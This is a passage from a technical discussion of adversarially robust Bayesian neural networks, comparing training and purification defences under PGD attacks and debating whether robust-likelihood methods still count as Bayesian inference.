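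Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness across these models. Three of them have 96% clean accuracy, but their accuracies after PGD are 6%, 60% and 67%. Among the models trained on random attacks, the two measures rise together, from 59% clean and 47% after PGD for the network trained only on learned attacks to 97% and 70% for the mixture. But the first network did badly on both because its training data included no clean images, so the pattern reflects the training data rather than how well each BNN approximates its posterior.

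The defences also did well in a test of the BNN's uncertainty, in which it had to reject pictures of clothing while an attacker manipulated both those pictures and the images of digits. Networks trained against mixed or learned attacks had higher selective accuracy than the purification methods at every attack strength.

Regression results were less consistent. On a wine quality dataset, PGD raised the undefended BNN's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19, but only from 0.79 to 0.90 after training on learned attacks. On California house prices, the BNN trained on mixed attacks had a higher error under PGD than the undefended one (0.52 against 0.43). Training on learned attacks lowered the error under PGD to 0.41, but raised the error on clean data from 0.20 to 0.33.

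None of these experiments includes a point-estimate network, although the paper's proofs supply suitable baselines. The training defence becomes standard adversarial training when it uses a single setting of the weights and a single worst-case attack. Purification becomes randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, when it uses a single setting of the weights, Gaussian noise as the attack and no preference among clean inputs. Running the same noisy or mixed attacks on an ordinary network would show how much robustness the posterior adds.

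### Is the result still Bayesian inference?

Feng and colleagues object that Adv-BNN, the robust likelihood and the method of Doan and colleagues all depart from proper Bayesian inference. If the training inputs change with the weights during training, maximising the variational objective no longer gives the distribution $q$ closest to the posterior of the original model.

Wicker and colleagues could answer that they do exact or approximate inference in a different model, one with a robust likelihood. They state that this likelihood is a well-defined probability, but its values across all the labels generally don't add up to 1, as probabilities should, because each label has its own worst input. For network 1 in the example above, the right class has a robust likelihood of 0.625. With two classes, the other has at most 0.05, so the total is at most 0.675. Adding an outcome that never occurs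 in the data could bring the total to 1, but that is an odd model of how labels arise.

*Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) has a more serious problem. Its method alternates between sampling weights that lower the loss and sampling attacked data that raise it. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both sampling distributions as its conditionals, so the sampler has no valid posterior to converge to.

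Their own framework is sounder in theory, because the averaged label probabilities add up to 1 if the channel depends only on the image and the weights. In practice, they train with a simpler lower bound that averages the logarithm of the probability over attacks. This gives the objective the same form as Adv-BNN's, with noise added to the attacked inputs. Their learned attacker also takes the true label as an input, so the probabilities again need not add up to 1.

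This objection weakens the case for crediting the trained networks' robustness to Bayesian inference and makes their uncertainty harder to interpret, but it doesn't make them any less robust. An attacker model that starts from the network's predicted class instead of the true label would avoid the problem with the sum, and HMC could then in principle sample from the resulting posterior.
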